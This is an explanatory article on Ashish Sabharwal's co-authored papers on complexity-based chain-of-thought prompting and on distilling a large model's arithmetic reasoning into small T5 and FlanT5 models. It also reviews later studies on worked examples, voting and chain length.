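# Ashish Sabharwal's work on complexity-based prompting and on specializing small models for reasoning

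## The two papers and the ideas behind them

Ashish Sabharwal is a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. In 2022 and 2023 he co-wrote two papers on getting language models, which generate text by predicting it one piece at a time, to solve problems that take several steps. The prompting paper is about what to put in a large model's prompt so that it reasons better. The specialization paper is about training small models on a large model's reasoning and what the small models lose in the process. Yao Fu is the first author of both papers, and both rely mainly on primary-school arithmetic word problems.

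*Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, by Fu, Hao Peng, Sabharwal, Peter Clark and Tushar Khot, proposed filling a prompt with the examples that have the most reasoning steps. They released the paper in October 2022 and presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Kigali, Rwanda, in May 2023. Fu did the work as an intern at Ai2 while studying for a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh.

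*Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* soon followed, in January 2023. In it, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reported that they had transferred some of a large model's mathematical reasoning ability to much smaller models. Litu Ou, also at Edinburgh, joined Fu, Peng, Sabharwal and Khot for this paper, and Clark did not take part. The team presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Honolulu in July 2023 as an oral, a talk slot that only a small share of accepted papers get.

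Sabharwal is third of five authors on the prompting paper and fourth of five on the specialization paper, so the claims in both are the whole team's. His background is in formal reasoning more than in language models. According to Ai2's profile page, *Ashish Sabharwal*, he took his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2005, spent five years at Cornell and three at IBM, and joined Ai2 in 2014 to work on probabilistic inference, combinatorial reasoning and discrete optimization. The prompting paper shows some of that background. The team expected hard examples to make good prompts because hard problems contain easier ones, an idea for which they cite earlier work by Sabharwal and Kyle Richardson on logical reasoning in language models. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which gives a chapter to each paper, Fu (2025) thanks Sabharwal, Khot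 and Clark for an introduction to machine reasoning.

Sabharwal has also worked on the theory of chain-of-thought reasoning. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that what an idealized transformer (the network design behind these models) can compute depends on how many intermediate steps it may write. A number of steps logarithmic in the input's length adds little. A linear number lets the transformer simulate any finite-state machine, and a polynomial number lets it solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

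### One word problem

Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much money does she have left?

A model can answer "8" straight away, or it can first write that five bagels cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars and that 23 − 15 = 8. These written steps are called a chain of thought, and asking for the answer without them is called answer-only prompting. In both papers, each line of the chain is one reasoning step, so this chain has two. The chain helps because whatever the model writes becomes part of its own input. After writing "15", the model can read it back and subtract it from 23, so it doesn't have to do the multiplication and the subtraction at once.

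Users usually get a chain of thought from a model in one of two ways. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the question, perhaps with an instruction, but no examples. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough. In few-shot prompting, the user first gives a few worked examples, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer. In the prompting paper's illustration, the example before the question about Olivia's bagels is about a dress. Asia buys it for $140, down from $350, and the question is what percentage she got off. The chain works out that she saved 350 − 140 = 210 dollars, and that 210 / 350 = 0.60, so the answer is 60. A typical prompt has eight such examples and ends with Olivia's question. The model continues the text, and since steps and an answer follow every earlier question, it produces them for this one too. The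 examples don't change the model itself, so they have no effect once they are removed from the prompt.

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different chains. Self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several chains and takes the most common final answer. If five chains for the bagel problem end in 8, 8, 20, 8 and 7, the method gives 8. The 20 comes from paying for only one bagel, and the 7 from a subtraction error. The method relies on correct chains agreeing and wrong ones ending in different answers, so it fails when a model makes the same mistake most of the time.

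Distillation, unlike prompting or voting, changes the model. A large teacher model writes out solutions to thousands of problems like Olivia's, and a small student model trains on them until it can produce such solutions by itself. In the specialization paper, Sabharwal and his coauthors kept only the teacher's solutions that reached the correct answer. This check is easy to run but imperfect, since a muddled solution that happens to reach 8 also passes.

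Instruction tuning is also further training, but with a broader aim. A model that has only been pretrained has learned only to continue text, so it might well follow Olivia's question with another question about bagels. Instruction tuning trains it on a wide range of tasks, each phrased as an instruction with a suitable response. If the range is wide enough, the model can also follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on. By contrast, Fu and the other authors use "specialization" to mean training a small model on one target ability and accepting that it will get worse at others.

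### What researchers believed in 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting was new when Fu started the internship. Jason Wei and colleagues had introduced it in 2022 with eight handwritten worked examples, which most later work reused. They had also found that the method hardly worked in models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Accuracy stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply once they were large enough. In a second paper that year, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that are absent in small models, present in large ones, and hard to predict from how the small ones improve.

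The evidence for this looked strong. With the handwritten examples as the prompt, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-002 solved 90.8% of the problems in MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, while the 6.7-billion-parameter text-curie-001 solved 3.8%. Making a small model larger within the small range didn't seem to help either, which is what people meant by a flat curve. Fu and colleagues tested Google's T5 models on GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, before training them further. The 250-million-parameter version scored 1.8%, the 760-million version 0.85%, and the 3-billion version 0.73%.

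By late 2022 there was already some evidence against this view. Hyung Won Chung and colleagues had instruction-tuned T5 on a mixture of tasks that included chains of thought, and the resulting FlanT5 models scored 3.0%, 6.9% and 13.5% at the same three sizes. The scores rose with size but stayed far below the 63.1% scored by the large model that later served as the teacher in the specialization paper.

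The threshold also mattered in practice, because very few organizations had the computing power even to fine-tune a model of 100 billion parameters. If reasoning needed that scale, everyone else could only prompt models that a company was willing to host. Google's LaMDA, PaLM and Minerva, which held several of the best results, were closed to outsiders. Fu and his colleagues ran most of their prompting experiments on OpenAI's models because the public could use them. They report that it cost $6 to $8 to test GPT-3 once on 200 questions, and $12 to $24 to sample fifty chains for each question.

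### From prompting to training

The prompting paper takes the threshold as given and addresses how to choose examples above it, when a user has room for eight worked examples. In 2022 people mostly chose by trial and error, and there was even an online marketplace for prompts. Retrieval, a more systematic method, looked up the most similar solved problems for each new question, but it required someone to have written chains for an entire training set, often more than 10,000 of them. Fu and colleagues wanted a rule that would work across tasks and require only eight written chains, and they based it on the number of steps in each example.

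The specialization paper examines the threshold itself. In a curriculum vitae, Khot (2024) describes its research question as whether smaller models can learn to mimic the complex reasoning of larger ones, "and at what cost". The authors hypothesized that a small model lacks the capacity to be good at many things at once, as a large model can be, but might become decent at one thing if training concentrated its capacity there. They concluded that the curve for small models is not flat after such training, and on that basis doubted that chain-of-thought reasoning is emergent at all.

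The second project is a natural next step from the first, because the prompting paper had found that complex prompts brought small models no meaningful gain. If better examples in the prompt don't help a small model, it makes sense to try training on them. In the thesis, Fu gives the general advice to find good data by prompting, which takes few resources, and then train on it, because data that works well in a prompt tends to work well for fine-tuning.

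But this is partly hindsight. The January 2023 version of the specialization paper doesn't cite the prompting paper, and the researchers didn't apply the earlier rule when they built their training data. They kept every correct solution from the teacher, long or short. Only the chain-of-thought format carried over from prompting to training. The specialization paper doesn't test whether the chains with the most steps are also the best ones to train on.

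### Test sets and models

The two papers share some of their test sets.

| Test set | What it contains | Use in the prompting paper | Use in the specialization paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Varied primary-school word problems, with chains written by people | Source of examples, and test | Source of training questions, and test |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic word problems, without chains | Test | Test on unfamiliar problems |
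| MathQA | Mathematical word problems with error-prone chains | Source of examples, and test | Not used |
| ASDiv and SVAMP | Primary-school arithmetic word problems | Not used | Test on unfamiliar problems |
| StrategyQA | Common-sense questions that need several steps | Test | Not used |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A varied collection of difficult reasoning tasks | Two tasks only: working out dates, and comparing penguins | The whole collection, as a measure of general ability |

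Small differences between the two papers' figures mean little, even on the same benchmark. The prompting paper's GSM8K results come from about 1,300 questions and the specialization paper's from 800, and the same large model has a baseline of 61.0% in one and 63.1% in the other.

That model is code-davinci-002, from the Codex line that OpenAI trained for programming. The prompting paper calls it Codex, while the specialization paper, where it is the teacher, calls it GPT-3.5. "GPT-3" in the prompting paper means text-davinci-002, a related model meant for ordinary text. The authors put both models at about 175 billion parameters. Codex was better at arithmetic, scoring 61.0% on GSM8K against 48.1% for GPT-3 when both had the standard handwritten prompt. The students in the specialization paper were T5, which had only been pretrained, and its instruction-tuned version, FlanT5, at sizes from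 250 million to 11 billion parameters.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones soon surpassed their scores. Fu tracks the later results. GPT-4 reached 92.0% on GSM8K in March 2023, before either paper had appeared at its conference. In September 2023 MetaMath, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for mathematics, scored 66.5%, above the Codex baseline. Another 7-billion-parameter specialist, Math-Shepherd, reached 88.4% that December. In April 2024 the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, a general-purpose model of about 8 billion parameters, scored 79.6%. On MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, the best result rose from 42.5% in March 2023 to 91.1% in May 2024, though for the later figure a second model picked the best of 256 attempts. Fu already regarded GSM8K as nearly saturated.

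Fu credits the gains in small models to more pretraining data, more mathematical data, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct steps. None of these required a bigger model, so the 100-billion-parameter threshold now seems to reflect how people trained models in 2022. Better training has also made the absolute scores in both papers outdated. Their comparisons, including the one between long and short worked examples, are more likely to remain valid.

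## Choosing worked examples and choosing among answers

Complexity-based prompting is easy to apply. Given a dataset whose problems come with written chains of thought, one counts the lines in each chain and puts the eight problems with the longest chains into the prompt. On GSM8K, these examples average 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the handwritten examples from Wei and colleagues and 2.8 for eight random GSM8K problems.

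Many datasets have questions and answers but no reasoning chains. For these, Fu and colleagues used question length as a substitute. They picked the eight longest questions and wrote chains by hand for only those.

The team expected a model that sees a hard problem to learn the easier ones inside it too. In support, they cite *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, in which Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) trained T5 to tell whether all the rules in a set of English if-then rules could hold at once. Training on hard sets gave higher accuracy than training on easy sets, both on hard problems (86.4% versus 77.1%) and on easy ones (92.4% versus 88.4%).

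That is decent evidence about training, but not about prompting. "Hard" there also depended on how tightly the rules constrained one another rather than on the number of steps. Richardson and Sabharwal also varied the size of the problems, which is closer to counting steps, and training on larger problems didn't fully prepare a model for smaller ones. On easy problems with five variables, a model trained on twelve-variable problems scored 94.5%, while one trained on five-variable problems scored 97.5%.

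### What the rule gained

The main results use greedy decoding, which means that the model writes a single chain and always picks the likeliest next piece of text.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Handwritten | 48.1 | 90.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT-3 | Random | 49.7 | 89.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT-3 | Most complex | 55.4 | 94.2 | 36.0 |
| Codex | Handwritten | 61.0 | 95.8 | 29.3 |
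| Codex | Random | 60.4 | 97.3 | 40.5 |
| Codex | Most complex | 66.6 | 95.8 | 47.3 |

The paper's headline gain is 18.0 points, on MathQA with Codex, where the score rises from 29.3 to 47.3. The 29.3 comes from prompting with handwritten examples that aren't MathQA problems. With eight random MathQA problems as examples, Codex scores 40.5. So about 11 of the 18 points come from using examples from the right dataset, and choosing complex ones adds the other 6.8.

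Random examples seem the fairer baseline throughout, since they are drawn from the same source as the complex ones. Averaged over the three datasets, complex examples improve Codex's accuracy by 7.9 points over handwritten examples and 3.8 over random ones. For GPT-3, the gains are 5.5 and 3.9. About four points is still a good improvement for changing only the choice of eight problems. On MultiArith with Codex, random examples do better than complex ones, by 97.3 to 95.8, though there was little room for improvement on that dataset.

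The results are less consistent outside mathematics. On StrategyQA, complex examples raised GPT-3's score from 66.9% to 77.0%, but Codex scored 73.9% with them, slightly below its 74.4% with simple examples. Both models gained nearly three points on the penguin comparisons, which is four questions out of 146. For date questions with Codex, the paper reports a gain of 3.6 points over the handwritten prompt, but the gain was actually 0.8 points, and 3.6 is the gain over the simple examples.

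Fu and colleagues also listed everything else they had changed in the prompt, which few papers do. On 200 GSM8K validation questions (set aside for trying things out), complex examples added 5.5 points, "Let's think step by step" added 5.0, and writing "Question:" instead of "Q:" added 4.0. If spelling out a label adds four points, the model is very sensitive to its prompt, so small differences between example sets deserve some suspicion.

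Complexity-based selection outperformed the other ways of choosing examples on GSM8K and MultiArith. On MathQA, retrieval beat it by 69.5% to 42.5%. Many MathQA questions have near-copies in the training set with different numbers, so retrieving the most similar problem almost gives away the answer.

### Steps or length?

Examples with more steps also make the prompt longer and increase the total amount of reasoning in it. To separate the effect of steps per example from that of total steps, the team compared prompts with 72 steps each on the validation questions. On GSM8K, eight examples of nine steps scored 58.5%, while 24 examples of three steps scored 51%. The total amount of reasoning is therefore not the only thing that matters, if it matters at all.

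Length is harder to rule out. The eight examples with the most text scored 57% on GSM8K, only 1.5 points below the eight with the most steps. That is a difference of three questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. The gap is larger on MathQA, where the longest examples scored 31% and those with the most steps scored 42.5%. The evidence that steps matter more than length therefore comes mainly from this one dataset, whose chains contain many errors.

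Fu and colleagues also tested a prompt that still had 72 steps, but with about 36 characters per step instead of the usual 74. GSM8K accuracy fell to 51%, the same as with the 24 short examples. They conclude that the number of steps is the most prominent factor "given moderate per-step length". For GSM8K alone, though, the length of the reasoning in each example would explain the scores about as well as the number of steps does.

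The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that complex examples beat simple ones. They did so on both datasets whether line breaks, periods, semicolons or the words "step i" separated the steps, with leads of 10 to 15.5 points on GSM8K and 2.5 to 8.5 on MathQA.

If complex examples work because they contain simple ones, they should help on easy questions. The text of the paper reports that complex prompts do better than simple ones on easy questions and equally well on hard ones. But the caption of the figure that plots these results gives the opposite pattern for GSM8K, with simple prompts better on questions of up to three steps and complex prompts better on longer ones. The text and the caption can't both be right, so this analysis can't support that explanation.

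Choosing complex examples did not help small models. The 6.7-billion-parameter text-curie-001 scored between 2.0% and 3.8% on MultiArith whichever examples it saw, which may only mean that it couldn't do the problems. The result for the 11-billion-parameter FlanT5 is more informative because that model could solve about half of them. It scored 51.3% with complex examples, 51.5% with handwritten ones and 53.3% with random ones. On GSM8K, it scored 21.0% with both complex and random examples. Fu and colleagues took this to mean that complexity-based prompting, like chain-of-thought prompting itself, works only in models above a certain size.

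### Worked examples in newer models

All these comparisons set one group of examples against another, so they don't show whether a model needs examples at all. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* on newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared zero-shot prompting, with an instruction to reason step by step, against prompts with eight examples that they chose by various methods, including the complexity rule.

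Cheng and colleagues first had to fix the scoring. On GSM8K, common evaluation software takes the last number in a model's output as its answer. Without examples, a model often puts its answer in a box, as instructed, and then writes more text containing a number, so the software marks a correct answer wrong. Examples teach the model to finish in the expected form, so they seemed to improve reasoning under the faulty scoring. When Cheng and colleagues read the answer from the box instead, zero-shot prompting scored higher.

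With the corrected scores, examples rarely helped the stronger models, no matter how the team chose the examples. The complexity rule beat zero-shot prompting on GSM8K in a few settings with four or six examples, but only by about 0.2 points, or around three questions out of 1,319. On the harder MATH problems, almost every set of examples lowered scores compared with using none. Solutions from much stronger models made somewhat better examples, but they seldom beat zero-shot prompting either.

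Weaker and older models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, still gained clearly. Qwen2.5 1.5B did not, although it is far smaller than Llama 2 7B, so the gain depends on how well the model already reasons, not on its size. This fits the 2022 results reasonably well. GPT-3 and Codex were large, but they were trained on far less step-by-step reasoning than today's models, so a good example could still help them.

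Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that strong models mostly ignore the examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely changed accuracy. But one of their results is hard to reconcile with this claim. Llama 3.1 8B made nearly the same number of errors on GSM8K with and without examples, yet only about half of them were on the same questions, so the examples did change the model's answers without improving them on average. The study also covers only mathematics, with one greedy run per setting.

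Examples can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models by giving them closely matched problems from the OpenThoughts collection, with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition, by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Copying from the examples caused part of the drop. In one case, the example and the new question both involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused an intermediate sum from the example even though it made no sense in the new problem, which was about divisibility. When the models instead drew general lessons from the example and then solved the problem without seeing it, their accuracy rose above their level with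 no examples.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found instead that examples usually helped reasoning models, and that one example worked better than several. Five examples raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions from 10.0% to 43.3%. But Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, measured 71.8% for the same model on the same test with no examples. Something in Ge and Liu's set-up probably lowered the model's score, and the examples recovered only part of the loss. Their result is therefore weak evidence that examples help a reasoning model that is running properly.

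### Voting among the longest chains

Fu and colleagues applied the same preference for complexity when choosing among the model's answers. They worried that a model sometimes guesses from a familiar pattern in the question instead of working through it, and that short chains are more likely to reflect such shortcuts. So they sampled 50 chains for each question, kept the K chains with the most steps, and took the most common answer among those.

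Suppose a model writes five chains for one problem, with 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2 steps, and their answers are 18, 18, 20, 20 and 20. An ordinary vote gives 20, by three to two. A vote among the three longest chains gives 18, by two to one. Restricting the vote corrects the answer if the chains that reached 20 left out a discount, but makes it wrong if the error is in the two longest chains.

The restriction made little difference. With complex examples in the prompt, it raised GPT-3's score on the GSM8K test from 71.5% to 72.6% and Codex's from 82.6% to 82.9%, or about four more questions for Codex. Nearly all of GPT-3's improvement over its single-chain score of 55.4% came from ordinary voting. On the 200 validation questions the restriction added 4.0 points, but the team also compared values of K on validation questions, and picking the best value can inflate the result.

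Voting usually worked best among the 30 to 40 longest of the 50 chains, so the method helped more by dropping the shortest chains than by relying on the longest. Voting among only the shortest chains was always worse than voting among all 50.

### Shorter chains in reasoning models

Hassid and colleagues found nearly the reverse in reasoning models. They sampled 20 chains per question from four models and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The scores below are averages over three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT).

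| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

Across the competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, the shortest chain beat the longest in all 16 pairs of model and test. A random chain beat the shortest in four of the 16, by 72.3% to 66.7% for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 and by less than two points in the others. Each competition has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the shortest chain's score by 3.3 points. The team left out chains that hit the length limit, many of which were stuck in loops. Including them would probably have made the longest chains look even worse.

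They turned this into a voting method that starts several chains at once, stops the rest when the first three finish, and takes a vote among those three. It beat an ordinary vote for nearly every model and number of samples, and it was up to 33% faster. Taking the first chain to finish worked well with few samples, but in three of the four models an ordinary vote overtook it as the number of samples increased.

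Hard problems can still need more reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used about 5,300 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) on easy competition problems and 15,700 on hard ones. But within each difficulty group, correct chains were shorter on average than incorrect ones, and a long chain was often a sign that the model was not making progress. Correct chains also had fewer words like "wait" and "alternatively", about 95 per chain against 352 in incorrect ones.

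The team also tried training on short chains. QwQ-32B wrote ten solutions to each of 1,000 questions, and the researchers fine-tuned other models on the shortest, a random one or the longest. A 32-billion-parameter model then averaged 57.9% on the competition problems after training on short solutions, 56.3% on random ones and 56.0% on long ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 18.0%, 18.2% and 16.8%. The paper claims that training on shorter chains improves performance, but compared with training on random solutions, it improved only the larger model's score, by 1.6 percentage points.

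The two papers measured different things, so these results do not refute complexity-based consistency. Fu and colleagues counted lines in solutions to primary-school problems, where a nine-line chain is a short paragraph and a two-line chain may have left something out. Hassid and colleagues counted tokens in chains that ran to thousands of tokens and had many false starts. In the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues studied, accuracy rose with the number of steps but fell with the number of tokens, because the models did so much rechecking within a step. A proper replication would sample short solutions from a current model without long reasoning, count their lines, and repeat the restricted vote.

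Both results could lie on one curve of accuracy against chain length. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, found that accuracy rises and then falls as a chain gets longer, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports the same shape for the reasoning models Qwen3 and gpt-oss. According to Wu and colleagues, the best length is longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models. Codex was weak by current standards, so it may well have been on the rising side, where longer chains are better. But competition problems are much harder than GSM8K, which should raise the best length again, so the curve is compatible with the reversal but doesn't quite predict it.

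### Writing a prompt today

With a current model, it is sensible to start with no examples, only a clear question and an exact instruction about the form of the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying this first and warns that telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" can make it perform worse. If the answers come back in the wrong form or style, adding a few examples is a good way to fix that. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends examples for format, tone, structure and accuracy. It advises making them relevant and varied, so the eight longest problems aren't an obvious choice.

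The complexity rule is still worth trying on an older or weaker model that reasons badly by itself. It is worth keeping only if it beats both random examples from the same dataset and zero-shot prompting on a few hundred questions, scored by a script that someone has checked by hand. If the budget allows several samples per question, an ordinary vote will capture almost all of the benefit. With a reasoning model, voting among the first three chains to finish is usually better and costs less.

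## Training a small model on a large model's reasoning

Complex examples in the prompt did not help FlanT5. In the specialization paper, Fu and colleagues instead put a large model's reasoning into the training data. They had Codex write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 training questions from GSM8K. Of the roughly 280,000 solutions, they kept the 130,000 or so with the correct final answer.

This filter skews the data towards easy questions, because a question that Codex solves 38 times out of 40 contributes 38 solutions, while one that it solves twice contributes two.

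T5 and FlanT5 have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Fu and colleagues arranged the training items in four formats that differ in what goes into each part.

| Format | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, with reasoning | Four worked examples and the question | Chain of thought and answer |
| Few-shot, answer only | Four questions with answers, and the question | Answer |
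| Zero-shot, with reasoning | The question | Chain of thought and answer |
| Zero-shot, answer only | The question | Answer |

They mixed all four kinds of training item. Earlier research had found that answer-only items improve performance, and that including examples in training items makes a model better at using examples later.

### Matching text or matching probabilities

The simpler way to train the student, which Fu and colleagues call sample matching, treats the teacher's solution as fixed text. Training raises the probability $q_t(y_t)$ that the student gives to the teacher's token $y_t$ at each position $t$. The loss is $-\sum_t \log q_t(y_t)$.

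Their main method, distribution matching, uses more of what the teacher computed. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the student can learn to reproduce those probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \sum_{v \in V_t} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

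Here $p_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the student's. The set $V_t$ has five tokens because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely ones. Fu and colleagues set all other probabilities to zero. They considered this a good approximation because the five probabilities usually summed to nearly 1. Storing the full distributions would have taken about 10,000 times as much space.

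Suppose the teacher is about to start a solution to the problem about Olivia's bagels. The numbers here are invented.

| First word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.46 |
| Olivia | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| Five | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| The | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Each | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The loss is 0.40, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training therefore makes "She" and "Olivia" more likely and the other three less likely. If the solution Codex wrote begins with "Olivia", sample matching raises the probability of "Olivia" and lowers everything else, including "She", to which the teacher gave a higher probability. Other solutions to the same question will begin with "She", so the two methods move the student's probabilities in much the same direction on average, but sample matching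 is noisier.

The results fit this. Distribution matching converged faster and reached a lower training loss, but the two methods gave about the same validation accuracy. Most later researchers have used plain text. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*: companies often don't release their models' probabilities, and different model families split text into different tokens.

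### Aligning two tokenizers

Fu and colleagues had the second problem too. GPT models and T5 use different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), so the fifth token of a solution for Codex may not be the fifth for T5. They aligned the two sequences by dynamic programming, which builds the best overall alignment from the best alignments of shorter pieces. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th token in one sequence and $t_j$ the $j$-th in the other, the lowest cost of aligning everything up to that pair is

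$$f(i,j) = c(s_i,t_j) + \min\{f(i-1,j),\; f(i,j-1),\; f(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The cost $c(s_i,t_j)$ is the edit distance between the two tokens, which is the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The three terms in the minimum correspond to a step forward in the first sequence, in the second, or in both.

Take "five bagels", and suppose GPT splits it into "five", "bag" and "els" while T5 has "five" and "bagels". The cumulative costs are:

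| | five (T5) | bagels (T5) |
|---|---|---|
| five (GPT) | 0 | 5 |
| bag (GPT) | 4 | 3 |
| els (GPT) | 8 | 6 |

The total in the bottom right corner is 6. Tracing back the route with the lowest total pairs "els" with "bagels", then "bag" with "bagels", then "five" with "five".

"Five" matches one to one, so T5's target there is the teacher's five probabilities. "Bagels" matches two GPT tokens, so Fu and colleagues discarded the teacher's probabilities and used a one-hot target, which gives "bagels" a probability of 1 and everything else 0. At that position, distribution matching becomes sample matching. In their own example, "atmosphere", the teacher gives "atmos" a probability of 0.99 and then "phere" 0.82. The product is about 0.81, but the student's target is 1.

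Later methods lose less information. According to *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024), the 2023 method also produced one-hot targets when paired tokens differed slightly, like "get" and "gets", and matching each token to the one with the most similar spelling avoids this. *FuseChat* (2024) found that matching tokens by how often they line up worked even better.

In *CSD*, Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) also recover information from one-to-many matches. If the student has a single token for "120" and the teacher writes "1", "2" and "0", their method keeps the first two digits fixed and varies the last. Multiplying the teacher's probabilities along each path gives a probability for every number from 120 to 129, which the student's single tokens can match. With students of about a billion parameters, this beat the best rival method by up to 1.8 points. In one setting, using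 only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens cut the average score by 1.74% compared with using all of them. Using five tokens may therefore have lowered Fu and colleagues' scores only slightly, though that comparison didn't test as few as five.

### Mathematics results by size

The table gives FlanT5's test accuracy before and after specialization.

| Size | GSM8K | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | Average | Gain |
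|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3.0 → 13.4 | 7.0 → 29.7 | 4.2 → 20.9 | 3.8 → 14.2 | 4.5 → 19.6 | 15.1 |
| 760M | 6.9 → 20.2 | 13.0 → 38.5 | 10.1 → 23.8 | 6.8 → 20.4 | 9.2 → 25.7 | 16.5 |
| 3B | 13.5 → 22.4 | 24.0 → 42.3 | 20.7 → 28.4 | 17.7 → 23.8 | 19.0 → 29.2 | 10.3 |
| 11B | 16.1 → 27.1 | 51.7 → 63.0 | 36.5 → 37.6 | 39.7 → 35.6 | 36.0 → 40.8 | 4.8 |

These are large gains for the smaller models. After training, the 250-million-parameter model did slightly better than a FlanT5 model twelve times its size without this training. The training questions all came from GSM8K, so the gains on the other three sets show only limited transfer, because their problems differ from GSM8K's mostly in the objects they mention.

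The 11-billion-parameter model improved mainly on GSM8K and MultiArith. Its ASDiv score barely changed, and its SVAMP score fell by 4.1 points. All four models also lost much of their general ability, as measured on BIG-Bench Hard.

Fu and colleagues compare the specialized 11B model's average of 40.8% with 35.9% for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, as evidence that a specialized small model can match a much larger general one. But FlanT5 11B already matched LaMDA before specialization, with an average of 36.0%. Fu and colleagues also describe the specialized model as slightly below the 60-billion-parameter PaLM. That is fair for GSM8K, where PaLM scored 29.9%, but PaLM averaged 53.4% over the four sets, and the teacher averaged 78.9%.

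The starting model mattered as well. These are GSM8K validation scores for T5 and FlanT5:

| Size | T5 | FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|
| 250M | 1.8 → 14.2 | 3.0 → 15.2 |
| 760M | 0.85 → 16.2 | 6.9 → 21.8 |
| 3B | 0.73 → 20.6 | 13.5 → 23.8 |

FlanT5 scored higher than T5 at every size, though at 250 million parameters the gap was only one point, or five questions out of 500. T5 gained more, especially at 3 billion, because it started so low. Fu and colleagues think FlanT5 is the main reason their 3B model outscored another group's distilled T5 11B on GSM8K, 22.4% to 21.9%. They acknowledge that the data and training settings also differed.

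### Does the threshold disappear?

T5's scores stay flat as model size increases before training, which is the pattern people had in mind in 2022, but they rise with size after training. Fu and colleagues call the new curves log-linear, which means that multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor adds about the same number of points each time.

The curves rise at every step, but it is less certain that they are straight lines. For specialized FlanT5 on the GSM8K test set, tripling the size from 250 to 760 million parameters added 6.8 points, roughly quadrupling it to 3 billion added only 2.2, and increasing it to 11 billion added 4.7. Results from four model sizes can show that a curve isn't flat, but they reveal little about its shape. FlanT5's curve wasn't flat before specialization either, so the new evidence comes from T5.

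In the introduction to the January 2023 preprint, Fu and colleagues cited these curves as evidence that chain of thought "might not be an emergent ability." They were more careful in the introduction to the ICML version, where they acknowledged that chain of thought may exist only at large scale for pretrained models and wrote that the curves become log-linear after specialization. However, the results section still says that chain of thought may not be emergent.

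The cautious wording is better supported. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), where they defined the term, Wei and colleagues did not claim that any particular size was necessary, and they expected better training data to let abilities emerge in smaller models. T5's ability to write solutions after training on 130,000 of them is consistent with that view, though it does refute the stronger belief that small models can't learn this kind of reasoning at all.

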